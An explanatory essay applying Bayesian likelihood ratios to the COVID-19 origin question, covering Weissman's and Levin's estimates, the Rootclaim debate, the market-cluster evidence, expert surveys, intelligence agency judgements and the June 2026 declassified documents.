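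Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of the opposite bias. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that researchers would choose one odd design for a virus, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would choose a second odd detail. Multiplying gives a 1 in 200 chance of both. But researchers who did one unusual thing may have had a reason to do another. If the chance of the second, given the first, is 1 in 2, the right answer is 1 in 20, and the simple product exaggerates the evidence against a laboratory origin tenfold. Repeating this mistake at twenty successive stages can produce almost any number.

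### When the data may be wrong

A likelihood ratio should include the chance that the evidence is not what it seems. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf, who believes in a laboratory origin, compares this with DNA evidence in court. The chance that an innocent person's DNA would match the sample by coincidence may be one in a billion, but laboratories mix up samples and people plant evidence, so innocent suspects match far more often than that.

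The same reasoning applies to the claim that a leak had only 1 chance in 10,000 of producing its first known cluster at the Huanan market. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the cluster would have appeared there anyway, either because doctors looked hardest around the market or because markets are good places for a virus to spread. The probability of the cluster under a leak is then

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02,

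or 1 in 50. The figure of 1 in 10,000 has almost vanished from the result, and arguing over whether it should be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000 would change nothing. Nearly everything depends on the 2%, which is a guess about model error, the chance that the reasoning behind a probability estimate is itself wrong.

Alexander accepts the principle but warns against taking it too far. Someone could invent a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and, out of modesty, give each a 1% chance. The sun would then have little more than a one-in-three chance of rising. So an allowance for error needs a reason, such as a known way the case data might be misleading.

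Wilf points out that if the market is 10,000-to-1 evidence for a natural origin and the genome is 10,000-to-1 evidence for a laboratory, then a 10,000-to-1 coincidence has occurred whichever origin is correct. An error in the analysis is usually a better explanation. Alexander replies that coincidences are common when people search through many facts about a virus, but that is also a reason to use smaller factors.

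### Averaging over uncertain priors

Weissman thinks his prior odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, mostly because no historical record shows how often this kind of research produces a virus that spreads. He therefore averages the final probability over a range of priors that reasonable people might hold.

The effect is easiest to see with only three people, whose prior odds of a laboratory origin are 10 to 7, 1 to 7 and 1 to 70. All accept Weissman's evidence, which multiplies each of their odds by 7,560. They end at 10,800 to 1, 1,080 to 1 and 108 to 1, so the probabilities they give to a natural origin are about 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.0092. These average 0.0034, or odds of about 290 to 1 for a laboratory, which is much closer to even than the middle person's 1,080 to 1. The third person accounts for nine-tenths of the total probability given to a natural origin. The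 first person cannot offset this, because their probability of a laboratory origin can exceed the middle person's 0.999 by at most 0.001.

Weissman rejects averaging the odds themselves, which would give about 4,000 to 1, more extreme than the middle person's view. Odds of 10,800 to 1 and 1,080 to 1 are far apart as numbers but describe nearly the same credence.

In his own calculation he uses a continuous curve of priors that allows for errors much larger than tenfold, which brings 1,100 to 1 down to about 85 to 1, a credence of 0.988. The method does not favour either side, because it would also pull odds of 1 to 1,100 up to 1 to 85. It also makes the result less sensitive to any one factor. If 3% of natural outbreaks of this kind would start in Wuhan, rather than 1%, the factor of 80 drops to 27 and the total to 360 to 1, but the odds after averaging fall only from 85 to 1 to 50 to 1.

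But the averaging covers only the priors. The five likelihood ratios stay fixed, and the only allowance for their uncertainty is the caution Weissman used in choosing them. More importantly, averaging cannot make up for omitted evidence, and his table has no factor for the early cases at the Huanan market.

### Levin's four factors

In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, the Dartmouth College economist Levin (2025) uses the early cases and estimates odds of 14,900 to 1 in favor of a laboratory origin. He starts from even odds, because several expert panels had declined to choose between the hypotheses, then multiplies them by four factors.

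The first factor, 2.3, is Levin's estimate of how much more likely the outbreak was to start in China if it came from a lab leak than if it had a natural origin. He estimated each country's share of the world's leak risk by counting its papers on bat coronaviruses and dividing by income per head, as a stand-in for safety standards, which gave China 43.6%. For a natural origin, he used the share of people living within the range of bats that carry SARS-related viruses, which gave China 19.4%. The second factor, 20, is the same comparison for Wuhan, given that the outbreak started in China. About a fifth of the relevant Chinese research came from Wuhan, which has about 1% of the country's population.

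Together these two factors come to about 45, compared with Weissman's 80 for the same fact. The results are fairly close, although the probabilities behind them are very different. Levin considers a leak from any bat-coronavirus laboratory in the world, which gives Wuhan a chance of only about 9%. Weissman considers a leak from one project with a Wuhan partner, which gives Wuhan 80%, but he has already assigned this narrower hypothesis lower prior odds.

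Levin's third factor, 27, concerns where the early patients lived. He divided central Wuhan into squares about a kilometre across and December 2019 into five-day periods, then tested two statistical models of where patients with no known link to the market would turn up. Both models use the distance to the nearest recent market-linked patient. The natural-origin model adds population density and whether a market-linked patient had lived in or beside the same square. The laboratory model uses density only on the northwest bank of the Yangtze, where the market is, and has a separate term for the southeast bank, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology and several other laboratories are. The laboratory model fitted the data 27 times better.

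However, the term for the southeast bank only marks one side of a river. An infected market worker could have carried the virus across to a crowded hospital or campus. If the natural-origin model included the same term, it would fit exactly as well as the laboratory model, and the factor would be 1. The factor of 27 therefore compares only two models, and each hypothesis allows many others. When Levin removed population density from the natural-origin model, the factor rose to 560 million.

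The last factor, 12, comes from the order in which stallholders fell ill. None of the seven who had symptoms by 20 December worked at a shop selling wild mammals, and four of them worked at the other end of that wing. This is fair evidence against a spillover at those stalls, but the group is small, and Levin himself estimates that Wuhan had about 44 infections for every confirmed case.

A colleague asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether Levin's paper should convince a sensible person that the virus had leaked. Gelman, in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, answered "I don't know". He thought the main difficulty was less the priors than the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Analysts must choose what counts as data, and "laboratory leak" and "market spillover" each cover many different stories that predict different things. Gelman meant this as a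 general problem rather than a criticism of Levin, and he had not worked through the biology. But the river shows how large the problem can be. Levin's prior odds matter much less, since even if he had started at 100 to 1 against a laboratory, he would still have ended at about 150 to 1 for it.

### The Rootclaim debate

Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that applies this kind of calculation to disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no background in virology, accepted the bet on COVID-19 and argued for a natural origin. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who trained in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. The debate ran to about 15 hours of video, and each judge spent roughly 100 hours on it. Both decided in favor of natural spillover.

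Alexander, who reported on the debate, listed everyone's factors side by side. In the table below, factors above 1 favour a laboratory origin, and the factors for related items are multiplied together.

| | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer (judge) | Van Treuren (judge) | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, including Wuhan | 4.4 | 80 | 128 | 165 | 16 |
| First known cases at the Huanan market | 1/4,000 | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/500 |
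| Other evidence from the market | 1/33 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two early lineages of the virus | 1/2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Features of the genome | 1/200 | 50 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| Whether the institute was able and likely to make it | 1 in a billion | 1/5 | 1/333 | 1/2,000 | 1/6 |
| Other considerations | 1/40 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| **Final odds of a laboratory origin** | **1 to 480 billion billion** | **533 to 1** | **1 to 1,300** | **1 to 285** | **1 to 17** |

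The starting odds include the chance of a leak and the chance that a natural pandemic would begin in Wuhan. Wilf, for example, put the probability of a leak starting a pandemic at 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. He assumed one natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years and a 1.5% chance that it would start in Wuhan, which gives a probability of 0.00075. Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of 80 to 1 for a leak. Both judges began with odds more favourable to a laboratory origin than Wilf's, mainly because they thought natural coronavirus pandemics were rarer than he did. They based their verdict on the rows below.

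Miller's column is not a serious estimate. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak to show what the calculation would produce without an allowance for human error, and Miller answered with an absurd figure. Alexander later apologised for presenting it beside Wilf's adjusted numbers. Without Miller's column, the largest and smallest totals still differ by a factor of about 700,000. The totals from Alexander and the judges, who had no money on the outcome, differ by a factor of nearly 80.

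The judges did not rely much on the arithmetic. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words before giving any, and doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren thought that such methods make a person's reasoning easier to inspect without making it more objective. So the table is better evidence of where people disagree than of what persuaded the judges.

Wilf complained that the judges had compared unlike numbers. He had cut his factor for the genome to about 20 to allow for error, although he could have argued for a million, while Miller's 1 in 10,000 for the market had no such allowance. He has a point, since allowing for error in only one side's evidence distorts the total. But the market factor in the judges' own columns is well below 10,000, so they had evidently reduced it somewhat.

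All five columns describe a virus that researchers had modified. The row on the ability to make the virus would not count against an accident in which a worker caught an unmodified virus while collecting samples. A total for laboratory origin should add the probabilities of both versions. Weissman thinks leaving out the unmodified version makes little difference, because the genome evidence favours the modified one. That is reasonable for someone who accepts his genome factors, but for someone who rejects them, an accident with a natural virus may be the more likely kind of leak.

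### What the market evidence can bear

The analysts' most consequential disagreement is in the row for the first known cases. Much of the argument goes back to two papers published together in *Science* in 2022. Worobey and colleagues drew the map of early patients' homes that centres on the Huanan market. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues studied the two early lineages of the virus, A and B, which differ by two mutations. They concluded that each lineage had probably passed from animals to people separately, which would be easier to explain with infected animals at a market than with one infected laboratory worker.

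Pekar and colleagues first put the odds of two spillovers at 99 to 1, then lowered them to 6 to 1 after correcting a coding error. Weissman says that the paper still contains errors and that fixing them makes a single introduction more likely than two. Alexander has not investigated these later criticisms and takes no side. The correction matters less than the publicity around it suggests, because both judges gave the lineages a factor of 1, which leaves the odds of each origin unchanged. Weissman also thinks that correcting the paper does not by itself shift those odds much.

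According to Astral Codex Ten, the erratum to the paper by Worobey and colleagues corrected mislabelled supplementary files and a wrong count in one of them, and did not affect the results. The statisticians Stoyan and Chiu raised a more serious objection in 2024, arguing that the centre of the cases, properly calculated, did not fall at the market. Defenders of the paper replied that the critics' own method, applied correctly, put the densest point at the entrance to the market's car park.

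Weissman suspects that doctors searched harder for cases near the market, because the patients with no link to it lived closer, on the whole, than those with one. If every infection had started there, he argues, the unlinked patients would be further down the chain of transmission and should live further away. Alexander answers that stallholders eat lunch in nearby restaurants and infect the neighbours, while shoppers who want unusual meat travel from across the city. He also points out that the market link became a criterion for diagnosis only on 3 January, and that 27 of the 41 patients known on 2 January already had one. These replies show that the cluster was real, but not that the record is complete. Even the earliest patients' links to the market are disputed. Alexander says that the first five all came from the market, but Levin, using WHO's 2021 report, counts three linked and three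 unlinked among the first six.

Even if the market cluster is real, we still have to estimate how likely it would be under each hypothesis. Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would show up first at the market at 1 in 10,000, because about that fraction of Wuhan's residents worked there. Wilf replied that the chance was 1% or more, because a crowded indoor market where the same people return every day is a likelier place than most. He also thought no more than 3% of natural pandemics would first appear at such a market, because most of the early SARS spillovers happened in restaurants and among other people who handled wildlife closely. On his figures, the cluster favours a natural origin by a factor of about 3. Alexander started with a factor of 10,000, divided it by 4 because the market was only part of the city's exposure to wildlife, and divided it by another 5 as a general allowance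 for being wrong, which gave 500.

Both sides cite later outbreaks at markets. Beijing had gone 56 days without local spread when a cluster appeared at its Xinfadi market in June 2020, and markets in Singapore and near Bangkok had similar outbreaks. Weissman counts three such cases among about 40 Asian cities of comparable size and estimates that a market cluster is only about 15 times more likely if the virus started at the market. Miller thinks the same outbreaks support his side, because investigators traced the Beijing cluster to contaminated imported salmon and he believes markets start outbreaks when infected goods arrive. But China had its own reasons to favour the frozen-food explanation. Even if that explanation is right, it shows only that a virus can reach a market by more than one route, which weakens the claim that a leaked virus could hardly have appeared at one.

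Weissman argues that the market is about 500 times less likely than other natural sources. He starts by treating it as about ten times less likely, because Wuhan had a very small share of China's wildlife trade, but his factor of 15 in the market's favor roughly cancels that. He then multiplies by a tenth for reports of cases before the market's, by a tenth for early patients with no link to it, and by a half for each of three other facts: all the market patients whose lineage is known had B rather than the apparently older A, none of the animals sampled there tested positive, and the virus's genetic traces did not correlate with those of likely hosts.

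Most of the 500 to 1 comes from the two factors of a tenth, which are the weakest. When WHO's investigators searched 76,253 patient records for earlier cases, they found 92 candidates and rejected all of them on review. Infections were doubling about every three and a half days, so a virus that had spread unnoticed for an extra month would have infected some 250 times as many people. If only one infection in 44 led to a confirmed case, many patients would have caught the virus from someone no doctor ever saw, whatever its source. As for the other three facts, one sample from the market did contain lineage A, and nobody reported testing the raccoon dogs. The genetic traces correlated most closely with a species of fish, and fish can't catch the virus, so the traces are a poor guide to any host. The evidence against the market therefore counts for something, but for much less than 500 to 1.

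### One factor and the total

Setting the row for the first cases to 1 changes Stansifer's result from 1,300 to 1 against a laboratory origin to 1.5 to 1 for it. Van Treuren's becomes 3.5 to 1 for a laboratory and Alexander's about 30 to 1. Wilf's and Stansifer's original totals differ by a factor of 700,000, but they nearly agree if the two swap only their numbers in that row. Wilf's result is then 1.9 to 1 against a laboratory and Stansifer's is 1.3 to 1 against.

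The same happens with Weissman's sum. Multiplying his 1,080 to 1 by Alexander's factor for the market leaves about 2 to 1 for a laboratory, and using Stansifer's factor instead gives about 2 to 1 against. This is a little unfair to Weissman, because Stansifer's factor of 2,000 assumes that a natural pandemic would very probably have surfaced at the market, and the Wuhan row must then use the same natural hypothesis. If Wuhan's wildlife markets had under a thousandth of the country's trade, as Weissman estimates, his factor for Wuhan would be at least 800 instead of 80, and the total would be about 5 to 1 for a laboratory. Miller would answer that Wuhan is a trading hub and could account for as much as 10% of natural outbreaks. The disputes over the market and over Wuhan therefore both depend partly on how much live wildlife passed through the city.

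Both extremes for the market row are hard to defend. A factor in the thousands requires near-certainty that the early case data are sound and that markets are ordinary places for a virus to spread. A factor of 2 doesn't account for the cluster appearing at one of the few places in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals. If everyone adopted the factor of 50 that follows from a 2% chance of error, the odds of a laboratory origin would be about 21 to 1 for both Wilf and Weissman, 1 to 1.7 for Alexander, 1 to 14 for van Treuren and 1 to 33 for Stansifer. These odds correspond to credences from 0.95 down to 0.03, so they would still fall on both sides of the 0.2 threshold.

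After that, the judges and Wilf differ mainly on whether the institute was able and likely to make the virus. Miller argued that its published lists contain no virus close enough to have been the starting point, and that it had no reason to hide one. Wilf's side replied that laboratories often have samples they haven't yet written up. The institute's records, which China still withholds, could probably settle the matter.

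## Weighing experts, agencies and missing evidence

Few people can judge whether a pattern in a coronavirus genome is natural, and nobody outside China can read the Wuhan Institute of Virology's records. Almost everyone with a view on the origin of COVID-19 therefore relies on virologists, intelligence agencies or officials, many of whom have something at stake. Their statements are evidence whose strength a likelihood ratio can measure, as it can for a map of early cases.

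### How much a statement is worth

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. In July 2021 an official of the Wuhan institute said that it had never designed, made or leaked the virus. An innocent institute would certainly say so, but a guilty one would also say so perhaps 98 times in 100, since a Chinese official must deny it "or risk disappearing", as a *Wall Street Journal* editorial put it at the time. (The editorial is among the papers that ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, declassified in June.) The denial therefore favours natural spillover by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. A confession would be nearly decisive, because an innocent institute would be very unlikely to make one.

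Expertise matters because it makes a person's opinion depend more on the truth. Suppose a virologist would say an outbreak had a natural origin 90% of the time if it did, and 30% of the time if it came from a lab leak. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a natural origin. If fear for the field's reputation raises the 30% to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5, so the verdict is weaker evidence even though the virologist knows just as much.

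If one virologist's opinion multiplies the odds by 3, ten virologists who had each studied the evidence separately would multiply them by about 59,000. If all ten had read the same two papers and trusted them, their agreement would count for little more than one opinion. Real experts fall somewhere in between, so the number of signatures on a letter is a poor guide to how much it should shift the odds.

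A source's interest in a conclusion is more reason to doubt its bare assertions than its arguments that other people can check. In September 2020 Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had fled Hong Kong, published a paper claiming that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. The two groups behind it had links to Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. An analyst at the State Department called the paper "nonsense" that misread the science and contradicted published work, while one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory initially thought some of the science looked credible and asked for a closer review. The links to Bannon were a reason to check the paper for errors, but the errors themselves were the reason to reject it.

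### What the experts think

In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues reported an anonymous survey they ran for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. They wanted to count experts' views instead of relying on claims about what "most scientists" think. According to the news site Medical Brief, the idea came from John Halstead, a political philosopher who was making a documentary about the pandemic's origin. A survey company emailed 1,138 people identified as experts by a fixed protocol, and 168 of them, from 47 countries, gave usable answers. About 46% were virologists and 44% epidemiologists.

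*Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* (Enserink, 2024) reports that experts on average gave a 77% chance to a natural origin and 21% to a research-related accident. Most allowed some chance of an accident, and about a fifth thought it was the more likely origin. The survey defined a natural zoonotic event as one in which an animal infected a person outside any virological or biomedical research, so a researcher's infection with an unmodified virus while sampling bats would count as a research-related accident.

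The average of 0.21 is almost exactly the 0.2 threshold for strict laboratory oversight in the earlier example, but few respondents may have held a view near it. If the fifth who favoured an accident gave it an average probability of 0.7, the other four-fifths must have averaged about 0.09. With the losses in that example, the minority would vote for strict rules and most of the majority for light ones.

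Only 15% of the people invited gave usable answers. Wain-Hobson, in *Specialist Opinion*, written for a group that campaigns against risky virology, concedes that such rates are common in surveys of this kind. Still, the low response rate could have skewed the result substantially. If experts who favour a laboratory origin were half as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be a third instead of the fifth the survey found. If they were twice as likely, it would be a ninth, so they would be a minority in either case.

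A more serious weakness is that only 22% of respondents said they knew of DEFUSE, the 2018 research proposal on which Weissman builds his laboratory hypothesis. Even that figure may be too high, because a third claimed to know a paper that did not exist. The survey still has some value, despite what some critics conclude, because an epidemiologist who has never heard of DEFUSE may know a great deal about how outbreaks start and how early case counts mislead. But most of these credences cannot reflect a document that supporters of a laboratory origin consider central, and nobody knows how much reading it would have changed them.

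Anonymity should have reduced the pressure on respondents to give a safe answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* objected that respondents might not trust the promise of anonymity, and that even a published average in favour of a leak could hurt their funding. If these concerns had strongly affected the answers, virologists should have favoured a natural origin more than epidemiologists, who have less to lose if a laboratory is blamed. Ackerman and colleagues found similar beliefs across academic backgrounds, which counts against a large bias, though the two fields share many funders.

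Halstead also commissioned a survey of forecasters who had no careers in virology to protect. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024) reports the views of people whose past accuracy had put them in the top 1–2% of participants in forecasting contests. Between December 2023 and February 2024 they exchanged more than 750 comments and ended at 74% for a natural origin, 25% for a research accident and 1% for anything else. Their agreement with the experts is some evidence that career interests did not bias the experts, but it is not independent confirmation, because the forecasters had to rely on what virologists had published. They also earned their records on questions that were resolved within months or years, whereas the origin of COVID has never been settled.

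### What "low confidence" means

American intelligence agencies report both likelihood, which is how probable analysts think a claim is, and confidence, which is how good they think the basis for that judgement is. Outsiders often confuse the two. High confidence means that several good sources agree. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility, so analysts cannot draw solid inferences from it.

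An agency that calls a laboratory origin "likely, with low confidence" still considers it more likely than not, but its estimate could shift easily with new evidence. An analyst could assign a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow because of a well-tested weather model, and the same probability to a coup abroad because of one diplomat's remarks, but one more phone call could easily change the estimate for the coup.

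Politicians have trouble with this too. An officer who briefed a House committee in September 2021 wrote in a readout, since released by ODNI, that nobody seemed to understand the term, even after hearing several times that it meant gaps in what the agencies had collected.

A "low confidence" judgment also omits the probability needed to make a decision. An agency that finds a laboratory origin "more likely" puts the probability of one above 0.5, but an agency that leans towards natural spillover could put it at 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.2, or at 0.45, which is above it. Low confidence makes the higher figure more plausible, because analysts who admit to big gaps in their evidence can rarely justify a probability as low as 0.05.

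### Where the agencies stand

| When | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Two agencies lean one way, one leans the other, and most do not choose | Low or moderate |
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies: natural. FBI: laboratory. Three agencies undecided | Low for natural, moderate for the FBI |
| Early 2023 | Department of Energy moves from undecided to laboratory | Low |
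| January 2025 | CIA moves from undecided to laboratory | Low |
| March 2025 | German newspapers report that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had put a laboratory origin at 80–95% in 2020 | Not reported |

These changes left five American bodies leaning towards a natural origin, three towards a laboratory and one undecided. The agencies have issued no new consensus since, as South Asian Herald's *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate* noted. Counting their positions as votes would be a mistake, because the agencies rely on much of the same reporting.

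Agencies that reach the same conclusion may also contradict each other. The FBI and the Department of Energy both favored a laboratory origin, but for different reasons. According to a 2023 *Vanity Fair* article that intelligence officials discussed in emails, the department relied on new intelligence about a virus under study at the Wuhan branch of China's Center for Disease Control, a separate institution from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If the FBI believes the virus came from the institute, at most one of the two accounts is right.

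The FBI's evidence is also hard to assess because an officer has disputed the bureau's account of it. In September 2024 the FBI's representative told a House subcommittee that an interview with a person, whose name is omitted from the released copy, had informed the bureau's judgement. The officer leading the briefing wrote the next day that the interview took place three months after the FBI reached its conclusion, and that the person said nothing about the origin of COVID-19. The officer concluded that either the bureau was withholding information from the other agencies or it had given Congress a wrong answer.

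The CIA announced its change on 25 January 2025, two days after the Senate confirmed John Ratcliffe, a long-standing supporter of the laboratory hypothesis, as its director. The timing may look suspicious, but newspapers reported that the review had begun under President Biden and relied on a fresh reading of existing evidence. The agency also continued to call both origins plausible. An agency simply trying to please its new director would probably have claimed more than low confidence.

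The CIA had come close to the same judgement earlier. James Erdman, a CIA officer who led ODNI's investigation of the origin, told the Senate in May 2026 that on 12 August 2021 the agency was considering a public judgement in favour of a laboratory leak. Five days later it had changed course without explaining why, according to The Washington Times (2026). According to the officer's account of the 2024 briefing, a CIA official told the subcommittee that he had stopped the shift towards a laboratory leak himself because of something that came in the day before publication. The released copy omits what it was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts had a good reason to wait.

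The German figure is the highest that any agency is known to have given, and it matches the band that American analysts call "very likely". But readers cannot check the underlying material, and the figure may not be independent of the CIA's judgement. On 3 December 2024, after a House subcommittee had endorsed a laboratory origin, someone in a CIA email chain asked whether Congress had "any idea about the Germans". If this unexplained question refers to the German estimate, the CIA knew of that estimate about seven weeks before announcing its own, and giving both full weight would count some of the same evidence twice.

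The oldest American judgement shows how easily a summary can change a probability. In May 2020 analysts at Lawrence Livermore identified four conditions for the escape of a modified virus, including a close relative of SARS-CoV-2 to work from and a lapse in safety, and judged that all four were met at the Wuhan institute. They placed "equal weight" on three scenarios: an escaped modified virus, an escaped natural virus and natural emergence. Taken literally, that makes a laboratory origin two-thirds likely, since two of the three scenarios involve a laboratory. *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, described the judgement as equal weight on the laboratory and natural hypotheses, which would mean one-half. The analysts may have intended neither figure and meant only that they could not choose.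 The four conditions are also weaker evidence of an escape than they seem, because they would have to hold if a modified virus escaped but could equally hold in a year when nothing did.

### What China has withheld

WHO's advisers judged natural spillover the best-supported origin, but WHO says it asked China for three kinds of information that neither it nor its advisers ever received. Each could embarrass the Chinese government whichever origin is true.

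| Withheld information | What it might expose after a leak | What it might expose after a spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of virus sequences from early patients | Infections that trace back to a laboratory | Earlier spread that officials missed or hid |
| Details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets | Little | Infected animals and a poorly regulated trade |
| Work and biosafety at Wuhan's laboratories | The accident itself | Unsafe practices that happened not to start the pandemic |

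A secretive government's silence is weak evidence of a laboratory leak because it would probably be silent after a spillover too. Suppose that China would withhold this information 95% of the time after a leak and 80% of the time after a spillover. The likelihood ratio of its silence is then 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, which raises a credence of 0.3 in a laboratory origin to 0.34. If a country that usually opened its records would withhold them 95% of the time after a leak but only 10% of the time after a spillover, the ratio would be 9.5 and the same credence would rise to 0.8.

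If full disclosure would have been good evidence for a natural origin, its absence must count slightly against one. On the first set of figures, opening the records is four times as probable after a spillover, so doing so would have cut the credence from 0.3 to about 0.1.

China's silence would be much stronger evidence of a laboratory origin if it had published everything about the market's animals and withheld only the laboratory records. The obvious explanation would then be that the laboratory had something to hide, but China withheld both. It has also tried to place the origin abroad, promoting imported frozen food as a source and calling for an investigation of Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory. A government that does not want the origin to be in China has a motive to hide evidence of both a laboratory and a market origin, and other states have denied outbreaks of each kind.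 The figure of 80% might therefore be too low, which would make the silence even less informative.

Some of the missing evidence was destroyed rather than hidden. In a call with the CIA in June 2021, Anthony Fauci said that China had made a mistake when it "cleaned" the Huanan market without looking more carefully first. In his view, officials had lost their best chance of proving a natural origin. Someone who suspects a leak might reply that officials did not want to know the origin. Disinfecting a market during an outbreak is such an ordinary response that it hardly favours either reading.

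The same test applies to American secrecy. In the September 2021 briefing, the officer would not name the scientists the agencies had consulted. Members of the House committee were furious, and several said they would no longer defend the agencies. The officer cited a policy of protecting sources, which would apply whatever the experts had said. The officer also said the agencies had consulted every expert the members named.

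### Private doubts and undisclosed interests

In March 2020 Kristian Andersen and four other scientists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that they did "not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". The paper did much to persuade journalists and officials that scientists had settled the matter.

A House subcommittee later released the authors' private messages, which were much less certain. In early February, Andersen had written that an escape from a laboratory was very likely, partly because the Wuhan institute was already doing that type of work. Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told the subcommittee in 2023 that they had taken the laboratory hypothesis seriously and changed their minds as evidence came in, including the discovery that pangolin coronaviruses had a key feature they had first found suspicious. Scientists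 should change their minds in this way, but Andersen's later messages are harder to explain. In April, a month after publication, he was still writing privately that he could not exclude a virus grown in a laboratory.

Republican staff of the Select Subcommittee (2023) argued that Fauci was behind the paper. Their report, based on more than 8,000 pages of documents and almost 25 hours of interviews, found that on 31 January 2020 Fauci "suggested" to Andersen that he draft a paper on a possible leak. Fauci also warned that Andersen would have to contact law enforcement if he concluded that there had been one. This shows that Fauci prompted the work, but not that he dictated its conclusion, since a person who wanted to bury the hypothesis would be unlikely to mention law enforcement.

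Other scientists in the discussion did consider the consequences of the answer. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had drawn heavy criticism for an experiment that made bird flu spread between ferrets, was very interested in discussing the origin further. But he wrote in emails published by The Intercept (2022) that more debate about the accusations would do "unnecessary harm to science in general". He may have been right about the harm, but it has no bearing on where the virus came from.

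The private doubts should lower the weight of the paper's verdict, since readers now know that at least one author was willing to sign a paper that expressed more certainty than he felt. They do not change the strength of the paper's arguments about the genome. The early messages do not make a case for a leak either, because the authors wrote them within days of first studying the genome, and candour does not make up for missing data.

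In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, was president of the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit through which the US National Institutes of Health had passed almost $600,000 to the Wuhan institute to study bat coronaviruses. In June 2021, *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in which he stated that his salary came only from EcoHealth and that the organisation had received no money from China.

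That answers the charge that China was paying Daszak, but he still stood to lose his funding and reputation if the institute had caused the pandemic. The Washington Examiner's *Fauci worked behind the scenes to cast doubt on Wuhan lab leak* reported an April 2020 email in which Daszak thanked Fauci for saying publicly that the evidence supported a natural origin. The signatories also had no access to the institute's records, so most would probably have signed the same letter if the virus had leaked. The letter is therefore very weak evidence of the virus's origin.

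Virologists as a profession have a similar interest. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Virology*, argues that attention to the idea of an engineered virus feeds an anti-science movement that endangers researchers and preparedness. The danger to researchers may be real, but virologists are still likely to notice it sooner than the weaknesses in the case for a natural origin.

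Officials have also adjusted their public statements to suit policy. Robert Kadlec, a senior health official in the first Trump administration, told an Australian newspaper that in early 2020 he had played down the possibility of a laboratory leak to encourage China to cooperate. He later led the Republican staff of a Senate inquiry that favoured a laboratory origin. By his own account, his early statements had little to do with what he believed, and he made his later ones in a job with different loyalties.

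### The documents of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released 67 documents, listed in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026). The accompanying statement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accused Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. Its headline treats a laboratory leak as established, although the agencies Gabbard oversaw had not agreed that one occurred.

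The documents do show that Fauci had access to CIA officials. On 4 June 2021 he spoke with them and White House officials by secure video for about 40 minutes. After an analyst summarised the agency's findings, Fauci asked what the medical records of the reportedly sick Wuhan researchers showed and recommended several American scientists. He also said that a paper on two early lineages of the virus was a clear sign of a natural origin. The CIA has no record of him visiting its headquarters to discuss the virus's origin.

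In July he pointed ODNI to an article and three of its authors, and officials argued over whether to follow up. One asked whether the study should take "a policymaker's recommendations", given the strong views he had expressed. Another called him a subject-matter expert who knew better than most who the real coronavirus specialists were. Days later, when staff proposed him as an outside reviewer of the draft assessment, a colleague rejected the idea because he was a customer for the report and many people would see a conflict of interest.

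This is evidence that Fauci steered analysts towards scientists who shared his opinion, and the analysts should have been more careful about that. The CIA had already planned to meet one of those scientists, Andersen, the following week. These exchanges don't show Fauci changing a conclusion. The agency was close to announcing a laboratory origin in August, two months after the video call, so his advice had evidently not persuaded its analysts.

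The charge that Fauci lied depends on the exact wording of the question and his answer. According to ODNI, he denied under oath in 2024 that he knew of or took part in discussions with intelligence officials about viral research. If the question was that broad, the June 2021 call contradicts his answer, because the readout records him discussing Chinese research on pangolin viruses. Proving that he lied would also require showing that he remembered the call and understood the question to cover it. Another document, from August 2021, refers to a whistleblower's complaint that he had misled Congress about gain-of-function research, but that is an allegation, not a finding.

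Fauci has denied wrongdoing and rejects the claim that American funding caused the pandemic. His refusal to answer senators' questions in July 2026 is weak evidence about his conduct, because an innocent witness with a competent lawyer would probably also refuse to answer a hostile committee. It is even weaker evidence about the origin of the virus.

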